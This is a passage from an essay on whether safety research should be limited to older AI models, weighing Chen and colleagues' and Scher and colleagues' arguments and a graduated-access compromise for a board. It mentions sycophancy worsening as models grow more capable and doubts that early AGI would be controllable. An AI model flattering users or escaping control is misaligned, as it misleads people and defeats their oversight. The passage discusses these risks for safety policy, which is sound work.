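The opposite objection is that an exception confined to old models would stall safety research. Sycophancy grew worse as models became more capable, so researchers who study only weak models may underestimate it. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may be too rare in weaker models for anyone to have written a test for them, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days.

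One good reply is that existing models still have many unsolved faults, so researchers would not soon run out of work. Another is that some results carry over to larger systems. The methods Chen and colleagues tested still helped in models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. But the originals had only about two to seven billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about a system far beyond today's best.

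Scher and colleagues accept that more capable systems would have a better chance of solving alignment, but they object that building them adds to the risk. They doubt early AGI would be trustworthy or controllable enough to do the research. They also expect some of the hardest problems to appear only at a capability level where people could not recover from a failure.

A board could compromise by giving safety teams access to slightly more capable systems each time their methods worked on the previous ones. This would be reasonable if each new danger first appeared in a form that people could survive and study. If Scher and colleagues are right about the hardest problems, the board would have no warning before the step that people could not survive.
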